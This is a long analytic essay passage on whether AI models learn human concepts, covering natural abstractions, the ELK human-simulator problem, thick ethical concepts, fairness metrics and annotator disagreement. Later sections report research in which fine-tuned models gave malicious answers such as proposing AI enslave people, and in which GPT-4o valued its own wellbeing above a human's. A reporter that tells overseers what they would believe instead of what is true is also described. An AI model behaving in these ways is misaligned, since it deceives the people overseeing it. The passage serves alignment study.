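Another reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thought the claim that there is one natural set of concepts was largely false, since different languages, cultures and academic fields have different ones. But he argued that a system that has to predict a picture's English caption has an incentive to represent the picture using English concepts. He was therefore optimistic that an AI system could cover enough concepts to include the ones people use, as long as there was a way to check which ones those were. His argument is close to the case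 for hypothesis enumeration, but it doesn't assume that all capable learners converge.

Word2Vec and GloVe recovered broad human categories, which supports his view for common concepts. These simple programs didn't need a deep understanding of the world to do this, because human writers had already done most of the sorting into categories.

On this view, we can trust a list for concepts that people wrote about often and clearly enough in the training data. A more capable model may need fewer examples, but it can't learn a private rule from text that contains no trace of it. Coverage would then be good for the age of majority, fair for "weed" and poor for one person's good shirts. This roughly matches what we found by asking how far each concept's effects spread, because writing is one of the main ways human conventions affect distant things.

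Human text could also leave gaps in a model's concepts. Some concepts are so obvious to the people who share them that nobody writes them down, and others belong to people who write little. A commenter on the same essay, drawing on a 1995 account by Edwin Hutchins, described how traditional Polynesian sailors travel between two islands by tracking where a third lies relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, which couldn't be right because the island is sometimes imaginary. The commenter added that the sailors had as much trouble understanding Western maps. A model trained mainly on the anthropologists' early reports could have learned "emergency refuge" as a proxy for the sailors' concept.

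### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even when people have written a lot about a concept, a model might learn what they would say about it instead of the concept itself. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this distinction precise in their 2021 report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People then train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal representations. People can check the reporter's answers only in cases they understand.

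Two kinds of reporter could pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor has represented about the diamond. A human simulator reports what a person who watched the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to train a direct translator and described circumstances in which each might produce a human simulator instead.

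The same two possibilities arise for a weed detector. Suppose a gardener sows foxgloves, forgets what the seedlings look like and labels them as weeds. A direct translator would classify them as wanted plants, because she sowed them and would be glad to see them flower, while a human simulator would call them weeds, as she did. The two would agree on dandelions and roses, which she judges correctly.

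Human mistakes can push training towards the simulator. Suppose she labels 1,000 seedlings and gets 20 wrong. A candidate that follows the intended concept contradicts 20 labels, while one that predicts exactly what she will say contradicts none. With an error allowance of 5%, each contradiction again counts 19 to 1, so the labels favour the simulator by

$$19^{20} \approx 4 \times 10^{25}$$

to one. A preference for simple candidates can outweigh this, but only if it takes at least 85 more bits to describe how she makes mistakes than to describe which plants she wants. Removing the mistaken labels doesn't solve the problem either, because both candidates then fit perfectly and the labels no longer help to choose between them.

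A simulator and a direct translator also differ when usage isn't settled. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* mentions disputes over whether a plant-based substitute is "real" meat. A simulator can predict that, say, 40% of people will answer yes, but a direct translator may have nothing to report, because no fact about the substitute settles how people should use the word.

How much this matters depends on who has authority over the concept. The owner of the good shirts can hardly be wrong about what "good" means to him, though he may overlook a stain on the back. Japan's parliament sets the country's age of majority, so anyone else can be wrong about it. A tourist in Tokyo in 2021 might well have mistakenly called a 19-year-old a legal adult, because the age of majority there was still 20.

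Besides labels, human text includes corrections, court judgments and accounts of what happened next. This gives some reason to expect a language model to learn both the concept of being a weed and that of looking like one to somebody. Distinguishing the two helps it predict sentences like "I pulled up my own foxgloves because I thought they were weeds".

Even with both candidates on the list, hypothesis enumeration may choose the wrong one. The program asks a person about cases on which the candidates disagree, and where the person is mistaken, the answer always supports the human simulator. The program could provide better evidence before asking, by waiting until the foxglove flowers or showing the gardener the seed packet. This works for mistakes that people can correct once they see more, but not for cases they could never judge.

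### When there is no longer a gardener to predict

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to a single belief. He guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to have an alien ontology, meaning that they divide the world in ways that don't match human concepts. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10–20%.

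In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into a system's internal language might be too long to fit in the system. Wentworth thinks it is more realistic that the translation would merely be very long, so that instilling it would need great precision. As a rough estimate for labelling, suppose the translation takes 10,000 bits and nothing favours it in advance over others of that length. Picking it out then requires at least 10,000 yes-or-no answers, whereas choosing from a dictionary of 32,768 entries takes only 15.

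Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping than Wentworth's summary. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expected larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on how a mind itself works. For example, a system that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", although he thought even this might be general enough for such a system to have a counterpart.

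Someone in the thread listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that don't depend on the mind of the person using them. Martin Randall disagreed about marriage. He wrote that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, whereas Randall would say they had. An inventory could handle this dispute fairly easily by listing marriage in church law and marriage in civil law separately, since people have written at length about both, but the labeller would still have to choose between them.

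In the longest exchange, a reader asked how a system that can talk with people and predict them could fail to use their concepts. Wentworth described a hypothetical system that models everything, including people, as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the physical object we call an examiner to award points, without needing to understand the questions as a person does. He said he was playing devil's advocate and that his own median expectation agreed with the reader's. His system resembles the human simulator, except that it predicts the person's answer without using the concept of a belief.

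The reader then asked why it would matter that the system lacked human concepts if it always acted as well as a system that had them. Wentworth answered that the system would act well according to its own representation of the goal. If you told it to improve a company in a way you would accept, its notions of "company" and "accept" might differ from yours in unfamiliar situations. The reader replied that the system could work out whether a person would say something counted as the company.

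Another participant argued that this works only while there is a person to predict. Once nobody is there to judge, "what a person would accept" has to refer to something in the system's own model. Training might have left the system tracking sound waves in a certain part of the room, or the contents of a certain computer's memory. These matched a philosopher's opinions while the philosopher was speaking or the computer held his books, but the system would keep using them after they no longer had anything to do with philosophy.

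The same argument applies to the garden. Suppose a robot learned to predict which plants the gardener would pull up. During training, "plants that she doesn't want here" and "plants that her hands will remove" gave the same answers. If she then moves away, the second description covers nothing, but the first still has a reasonably clear meaning, at least for the kinds of plant she knew.

Ebenezer Dukakis objected that reading a person's opinions out of the model would be a routine task during training, so the system should become good at it. He added that developers test models on examples they kept out of training, so they would notice a method that fails on new ones. He also argued that training a model on huge amounts of English strongly rewards reliable translation between its internal concepts and English, which should bias those concepts towards an English speaker's. He thought the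 example depended on giving the system near-omniscience, which is a different problem from alien concepts.

The other participant replied that test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. If a philosopher was present in every example, the misleading quantity will pass the test too.

Both sides are partly right. A person's absence is only one of many ways new cases can differ from old ones, and the argument includes no estimate of how likely training is to settle on such a strange proxy. Language models also learn mostly from the words of people who aren't there, so a method that required the author's presence would fail from the start. But Dukakis's tests can't rule out a proxy that matches the intended concept in every available example.

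Two other comments count against the quantum system as a picture of a model that learned from text. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that knowing the right answer to a mathematical problem helps you predict the mistakes that a wide range of students will make on it. For the same reason, the concept of a weed helps a model predict what people say about weeds, including their mistakes. David Jilk argued that a system with no access to human concepts couldn't understand human science books, so it would have to rediscover electrons by experiment. His argument is persuasive for a system that learns by reading, although such a system might understand physics textbooks very well and one gardener's preferences badly.

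### Explaining a category in words

A person whose concept isn't on the list can try to describe it, for example by saying that his good shirts are the ones with a collar and no fraying that he would wear to dinner. The model can then build the category from concepts it already has, even though it never saw the shirts in training. A description can also be far more efficient than labels, since one sentence naming three listed concepts replaces about 43 well-chosen questions.

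A category composed from other concepts needn't be natural. Filan mentions an object philosophers sometimes imagine, made of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of someone's hat. It is a terrible abstraction, but anyone can tell what belongs to it once you specify the three bits. A person and a model therefore don't need to converge on the new category, but they still have to share the concepts they build it from.

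A commenter on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* notes that laws and norms can give people a shared meaning for a word that has no natural one. But there are so many possible meanings that people still need an efficient way to coordinate on one, so the commenter expects these definitions, too, to depend eventually on other, natural concepts. The age of majority, for instance, depends on birth dates and countries. "Amber" depends on payments and deadlines if the company follows its written rule, but on a manager's hunches if she makes exceptions that nobody records.

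Dwarf planets are a favourable case because their definition mostly combines concepts that a model trained on text from before the definition would already have. Astronomers defined them as bodies that orbit the Sun, are nearly round, have not cleared the neighbourhood of their orbit and are not satellites. The model would still need to learn what counts as clearing a neighbourhood, which astronomers have argued about.

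Definitions of older concepts are often less faithful. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* recalled that American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let them forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. The commenter took this as evidence that people reshape their concepts to suit their goals. Wentworth thought the concept of owning land had stayed the same and the old definition had been a bad attempt to capture it.

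If Wentworth is right, a verbal definition can itself be a proxy, and a model that applies it perfectly will still make mistakes in new situations. If the commenter is right, the new situation changed what people meant, and no earlier definition could have been complete. Either way, the person has to look at examples as they arise.

In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang and colleagues found only a modest gain when users did this with borderline pictures, which suggests that the starting phrase and the model's existing concepts accounted for much of the result. But phrases such as "healthy food" already have a public meaning that the model could have learned from text. No public meaning determines which shirts are someone's good ones, so everything that sets them apart must come from the owner's explanation and his answers about particular shirts.

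## Value-laden concepts

A value-laden concept, such as "cruel" or "fair", is one whose correct application depends on an evaluation. People can easily be wrong about how such a word applies. Someone who tells a joke at a friend's expense may deny that it was cruel, and the friend can give reasons for thinking that it was. People have written about these words for thousands of years, so a language model has plenty of material to learn from. But much of that material is disagreement, and a model could learn all of it without finding a standard for sorting cases that everyone had in mind.

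### The things people value and the values themselves

In the discussion of his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth says he thinks the things people value are probably natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, and not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He leaves open whether human values themselves are natural abstractions, because cultures differ far more in their values than in what they count as a tree.

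Suppose two people are labelling farming practices as cruel or not cruel, and they agree about how much the hens suffer and how much cheaper the eggs become. Both score the suffering and the benefit from 1 to 10. One calls a practice cruel when the suffering exceeds the benefit, and the other only when it is more than twice the benefit. They then disagree about 25 of the 100 possible combinations of scores, although they share every concept that goes into the judgement.

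An inventory that contained "suffering" and "benefit" as matters of degree could still express both concepts, because they differ only in the weight given to benefit. About ten well-chosen questions are enough to find one weight among a thousand. Real judgements of cruelty also depend on motives, alternatives and who consented, and nobody knows whether these factors combine in any simple way.

### The argument of "Alignment by Default"

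In the essay, Wentworth asks whether an AI system might come to pursue human values without any special research effort. He first imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains their values in the sense that it can predict everything they do, but it would be hard to locate those values in it, just as it would be hard to locate the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest.

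Many real neural networks that learn to predict data represent "tree" in a simple way, such as by the activity of one unit or along one direction. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction.

Wentworth then argues that such a network might also represent human values simply, even though they are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is a complicated jumble too, but the concept "tree" summarises what we can learn from one tree about others far away. The concept "human" does the same for people. He suggests that values are one component of that summary, much as a branching pattern is one component of what we know about a tree.

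The next step is to train the network on labels for what people want. These labels are a proxy for human values, since they also reflect how people collected them. If the labels are noisy enough, the network may do well by using the representation of human values it already has, without learning the quirks of the labelling process. The labels would have to be good enough for the network to identify human values but too poor for it to learn those quirks. Wentworth warns that there may be no labels that meet both conditions.

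He estimated a 70% or so chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance of success given such a representation. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%.

Wentworth later said that the 70% was for the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions. He had since raised it to at least 85%. The combined claim is narrower than the essay's wording suggests, and he has admitted that the essay explained the difference badly. A network that has the concepts "hen", "suffering" and "egg" might still lack anything that matches a person's judgement about hen farming.

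In the discussion, Wentworth replied to a related point that his argument only requires values to be simple relative to the natural abstractions a system has already learned. The weight in the hen example is simple in this sense. Another participant said that unlabelled observations can reduce the number of labels needed to learn human values, but not to zero.

### Values as people talk about them

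"Human values are a natural abstraction" could mean that almost any advanced mind would form the concept, as it would form the concept of a sphere, or only that any mind that dealt with people would form it. An alien that had never met us would have no reason to form a concept of the exact shape of the human body, but it would soon need one if it lived among us. For a pretrained model's concepts to cover human values, only the second, weaker claim needs to be true, because the model learns from data that people produced.

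One commenter on *Alignment By Default* thought a model needs even less than this, since it could pick up a concept of human values from how people use the phrase. But he expected that concept to be "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". He thought a system that promoted what the average YouTube video means by human values would produce a lot of showy virtue and little real improvement. He contrasted this with human values as an ideal philosopher would understand them after long reflection, a concept he said he wouldn't recognise even after seeing ten examples.

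A labeller may know that a listed concept isn't the intended one but be unable to supply examples that would identify the right one. The problem also arises within one person, who may want to eat less yet often overeat and then fast. A model that predicts this behaviour well could list "alternating feasts and fasts" as what the person values, though the person would endorse only eating less.

Wentworth's first check for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually tell what he is talking about from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thought human values obviously passed. He was less sure about evolutionary fitness, which people usually get wrong until someone defines it. But he later called himself agnostic about human values. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions, though perhaps only in an environment made up mostly of human minds.

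The test is weak evidence for coverage. Its results, like children's success at learning words, could reflect the similarity of human brains. People can also feel they understand a concept that nothing could satisfy. One reader gave the example of an ideal voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow listed several reasonable-sounding conditions for such a rule and proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet them all. A stricter test would give several people the same few examples of cruelty and then check whether they sorted new, difficult cases the same way.

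### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it both evaluates and describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a bad act isn't selfish unless the person gives some priority to himself over others. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate with little description. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985.

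In 1981 John McDowell argued against philosophers who divided value-laden concepts into a neutral description and an attitude. On their view, "cruel" might pick out acts with some factual feature and add disapproval. Someone could then learn which acts are cruel from the factual feature alone, without understanding why anyone disapproves. McDowell thought that a person without this understanding couldn't do so. They could memorise a list of acts that people had called cruel but wouldn't know which new acts belonged on it.

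Cruel acts look varied. They include pulling the wings off a fly, ignoring a shy guest all evening, and giving a child a puppy only to take it away. Explaining why each act is cruel tends to involve words such as "needless" or "callous", which are themselves evaluative. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes a passage in which McDowell says that, however long the list of cases, there may be no way to group just those cases in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness.

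Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that descriptive information guides our moral judgements. We might think an act wrong because it broke a promise, change our minds on learning that it saved a life, and change them back on learning that it also caused many deaths. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, learners would have nothing to carry over to the next case.

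*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which offers a limited defence of shapelessness, describes their objection as an appeal to the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. A defender of McDowell can accept this and say that what the cases share is evaluative. On this view, children learn "cruel" by coming to share an outlook from which the cases look alike.

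People agree about whether new kinds of acts are cruel far more often than chance would predict. If verdicts about cruelty followed no pattern, someone who had heard a thousand of them could do no better than chance on a new kind of act, so Jackson and colleagues must be right that something guides people's verdicts.

People may apply value-laden concepts by relying on a human reaction, such as horror at pointless suffering. Someone who has the reaction needs few examples to learn the concept, because they can sort most cases by how they react. To a learner without it, the same examples could look almost random. The reaction presumably depends on facts about the act that a brain can detect, so in a loose sense there is a descriptive pattern, but it could be far too long to state or search for.

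McDowell's supporters usually make a stronger claim than this. Väyrynen explains that they think no descriptive pattern exists even in principle, so showing that a pattern is too complicated to put into words wouldn't prove them right. He finds no direct argument for the stronger claim in the literature. The most he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that it may be true for all we know. The distinction makes little difference for hypothesis enumeration, because a program can't find a pattern that would take trillions of steps to reach.

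Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness is not specific to value concepts. The states we call "pain" or "belief", for example, may share nothing that we can specify without psychological terms. If he is right, shapelessness gives us no more reason to expect a model to lack the concept "cruel" than the concept "belief".

### An outsider who has read the insiders

If Jackson and colleagues are right, an inventory with enough non-evaluative concepts could in principle express "cruel" by combining them. Their argument doesn't limit how many concepts the combination would need or show that a given model has already learned that combination.

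If McDowell is right, no combination of non-evaluative concepts will match "cruel" exactly, so the inventory needs at least one evaluative concept. That would be a serious problem for a model trained only on recordings of bodily movements, but it is less serious for a language model, whose training text includes people explaining why they found things cruel.

A model doesn't have to share an outlook to represent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the example of "chaste", which an anthropologist might study without accepting the sexual morality behind it. Williams, who supported McDowell's argument, said the anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the word. Similarly, an atheist who knows a religion well can predict what its believers will call blasphemous. McDowell's argument is about an outsider who can't enter into the outlook even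 in imagination, and it doesn't show that a language model must be such an outsider.

A model may still have learned only what people would say about cruelty. A good test would use a practice that is new to the model. If people who understood the practice later came to see it as cruel for reasons they already accepted, a model with the concept of cruelty should have been able to predict this from the facts.

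A concept's name may also be a poor guide to which acts it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the idea that a neutral description could match an evaluative word in every possible case, and compares this to how "H₂O" matches "water". People knew what water was long before anyone discovered its composition, which they couldn't have worked out from the word's meaning. Likewise, an inventory could contain an entry that covers exactly the cruel acts, with a description that no labeller would recognise as cruelty.

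Other descriptions sound right but leave out the evaluation. Suppose a labeller who disapproves of overt sexual display marks every instance of it as "lewd". The labels fit both "overt sexual display" and "overt sexual display, which is wrong", and the two descriptions agree on every case as long as the labeller's morals stay the same. If the labeller later decides that there is nothing wrong with such displays, only the first description still applies to them. A program that had kept only one of the two could no longer tell which the labeller had meant.

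### Three ways to be fair

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that certain features of it as a distribution make it good. The meaning of the word doesn't specify those features, so two people could mean the same thing by "just" but disagree about whether a distribution must be equal or must reward effort. If a concept is a way of sorting cases, they have different concepts even though they mean the same thing by the word.

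In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica considered this unfair. The company behind COMPAS replied that the program was fair because a high rating was about equally accurate for both groups.

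Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both could be right about the figures. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. Together these determine the false-positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who don't reoffend:

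$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate}).$$

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B reoffend. A program that predicts who will reoffend has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both groups. In group A, it correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 100, or 20%, of the 500 who don't reoffend. In group B, it correctly flags 160 people and wrongly flags 40, or 5%, of the 800 who don't reoffend. People who don't reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

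Changing the program moves the inequality elsewhere. Each program in the table treats the groups equally on two of the measures.

| Program | Precision, A and B | Miss rate, A and B | False-positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% |
| Second | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Third | 80%, 80% | 80%, 20% | 5%, 5% |

The second program equalizes false-positive rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, and the third does so by missing 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect program can be equal on all three measures.

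Any learner that can count can represent all three kinds of equality, as well as others, such as flagging the same share of each group, so coverage is not a problem here. The candidate definitions are few and exact, but nothing in the data determines which of them is fairness. The two groups' base rates determine which combinations of equalities are possible, but not which inequality is acceptable.

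One can ask the labeller about the three programs in the table, which are good test cases. A labeller who accepts only the first probably cares most about what a flag means. But many people will find something wrong with all three. The candidate that best fits their answers is "equal on every measure", but no available program can satisfy it, just as no available voting rule is ideal. The procedure would then identify the labeller's concept correctly but not help anyone choose a program. To choose, the labeller has to decide which inequality is least bad, and may not have had a view about that before seeing the table.

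### A broad distinction between good and bad

Experiments suggest that language models represent something evaluative, although it may be very general. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise at odds with human interests, including proposals that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

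As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same kind of insecure code, but with users saying they needed it for a computer security class. That copy didn't become broadly malicious, which showed that the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose and not on insecure code alone.

Later in 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for what had changed inside such models. In "Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment", they fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of harmful advice and extracted a direction associated with bad behaviour from one version. Removing that direction from the versions trained on other sets also sharply reduced their bad behaviour.

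Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder for a similar purpose in "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment". They found several dictionary entries that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The entry that controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. This is encouraging for hypothesis enumeration because the concept was in a list that someone could read.

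The simplest explanation of these results is that pretraining gives models a broad distinction between good and bad conduct, which narrow training can shift. But the distinction might instead be between kinds of character, and the model may have learned to write like a villain. Villains are often easy to recognise in fiction, but in real life decent people sometimes do cruel things. "What a villain would do" would therefore be a good proxy for "bad" in many stories but a poor one in a hospital or an office.

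These experiments also provide little evidence of convergence between independent learners, because Soligo and colleagues compared versions of one pretrained model, which shared most of their training. A broad good–bad distinction is also closer to a thin concept than a thick one. Suppose someone labels a set of stories for cruelty, and all the stories without cruelty happen to be pleasant. "Bad" would then fit the labels as well as "cruel" does. Adding a story about tax fraud, which is bad but not cruel, would distinguish the two concepts if the list of candidates also included "cruel" or something near it.

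### When models' preferences converge

A model could represent what people value and also have preferences of its own, in the limited sense that its choices follow a stable ranking. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mazeika and colleagues investigated such rankings by writing 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asking language models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

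They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x$, and the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes each vary by 1 and their averages also differ by 1, a model should choose the better one 76% of the time. A set of choices that follows no ranking will fit this formula badly.

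A utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. These models were also less likely to prefer outcome A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triplets, but the rate fell below 1% for the largest models. More capable models also had more similar utilities.

Few people would endorse everything the models converged on. Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of people saved from illness to estimate how GPT-4o traded lives in one country against lives in another. The model appeared to value one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

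Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute such conclusions in "Randomness, Not Representation". They found that the preferences and cultural values language models express can change substantially with a question's format. In a case study on the value of lives in different countries, they showed that the apparent ranking depended on forcing the model to choose between two options. When the model could answer that the options were equally good, it mostly did.

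Their criticism casts doubt on whether the exchange rates describe what GPT-4o would do in practice. It doesn't fully explain the main trend, because pure noise wouldn't fit a single ranking or correlate across models, though a weak but consistent tendency could. Overlapping training data could account for much of the agreement between models, as with their shared mistakes.

If the trend is real, it is evidence against a hopeful version of the natural abstraction argument, in which capable models converge on good values because those values are there to be discovered. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a model's concepts cover what humans mean, because Mazeika and colleagues measured which outcomes the models chose, not which concepts they contained. GPT-4o can explain the principle that all lives have equal value, regardless of what its forced choices suggest. A program that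 takes candidate concepts from a model should therefore not use the model's preferences to rank them.

### Whose idea of offensive

The people who label value-laden concepts also disagree, often systematically. Companies pay large numbers of people to mark text as offensive, toxic or unsafe, then usually combine their answers by majority vote. Majority vote works well if the labelers are all trying to apply the same concept and sometimes make mistakes.

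Sap and colleagues tested that assumption in "Annotators with Attitudes" (2022) by asking labellers in the United States to rate posts for offensiveness and to answer questions about their own beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than others did, but rated posts in African American English as more offensive. A higher bar for offence alone would have lowered both ratings, so the pattern suggests that these labellers also sorted posts differently.

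Later studies have recruited more varied labellers. For the D3CODE data set, Davani and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from over 4,000 people in 21 countries on about 4,500 sentences. What people found offensive varied substantially by region, and their individual moral values helped explain the differences. In "Whose View of Safety?", Rastogi and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of pictures that image generators made from 1,000 prompts. Demographic groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the pictures, and the differences depended on what the pictures showed.

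Most older data sets can't reveal such patterns because only a few people rated each item. If a group makes up 5% of labellers and five random labellers rate each post, about 77% of posts will have no rating from the group. When one member of the group does rate a post, the other four raters can outvote them. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) therefore built a data set, DICES, in which more than 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. A group of the same size would contribute about five ratings per conversation.

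An inventory could list each group's concept separately. In "Dealing with Disagreements" (2022), Davani and colleagues trained one network with a shared internal representation and a separate output for each labeller. Across seven tasks, this did as well as or better than training on majority votes. The shared representation evidently contained enough information to reproduce many people's verdicts. Listing a separate concept of "offensive" for each group would also require only a few more well-chosen questions.

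Demographic groups may be the wrong basis for listing concepts, though. Orlikowski and colleagues ("Beyond Demographics", 2025) trained language models to use age, gender and similar attributes to predict how particular people would label texts. The predictions improved mainly because the models learned the habits of individual labellers, but the models learned little about how those attributes relate to judgements. A list with one concept for young women and another for older men could therefore misrepresent many people in both groups, even if the groups' averages differ.

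This is less of a problem when a program serves one person, because that person's answers can select a concept from the list without anyone assigning them to a group. A filter on what millions of people can post has to apply one standard to everyone, or someone has to decide whose standard applies where. Suppose the program has perfectly identified the concepts of two groups, and they disagree about a joke. Asking more members of each group will only confirm the disagreement. Someone still has to decide whether to give more weight to the people the joke is about than to the people who want to tell it.
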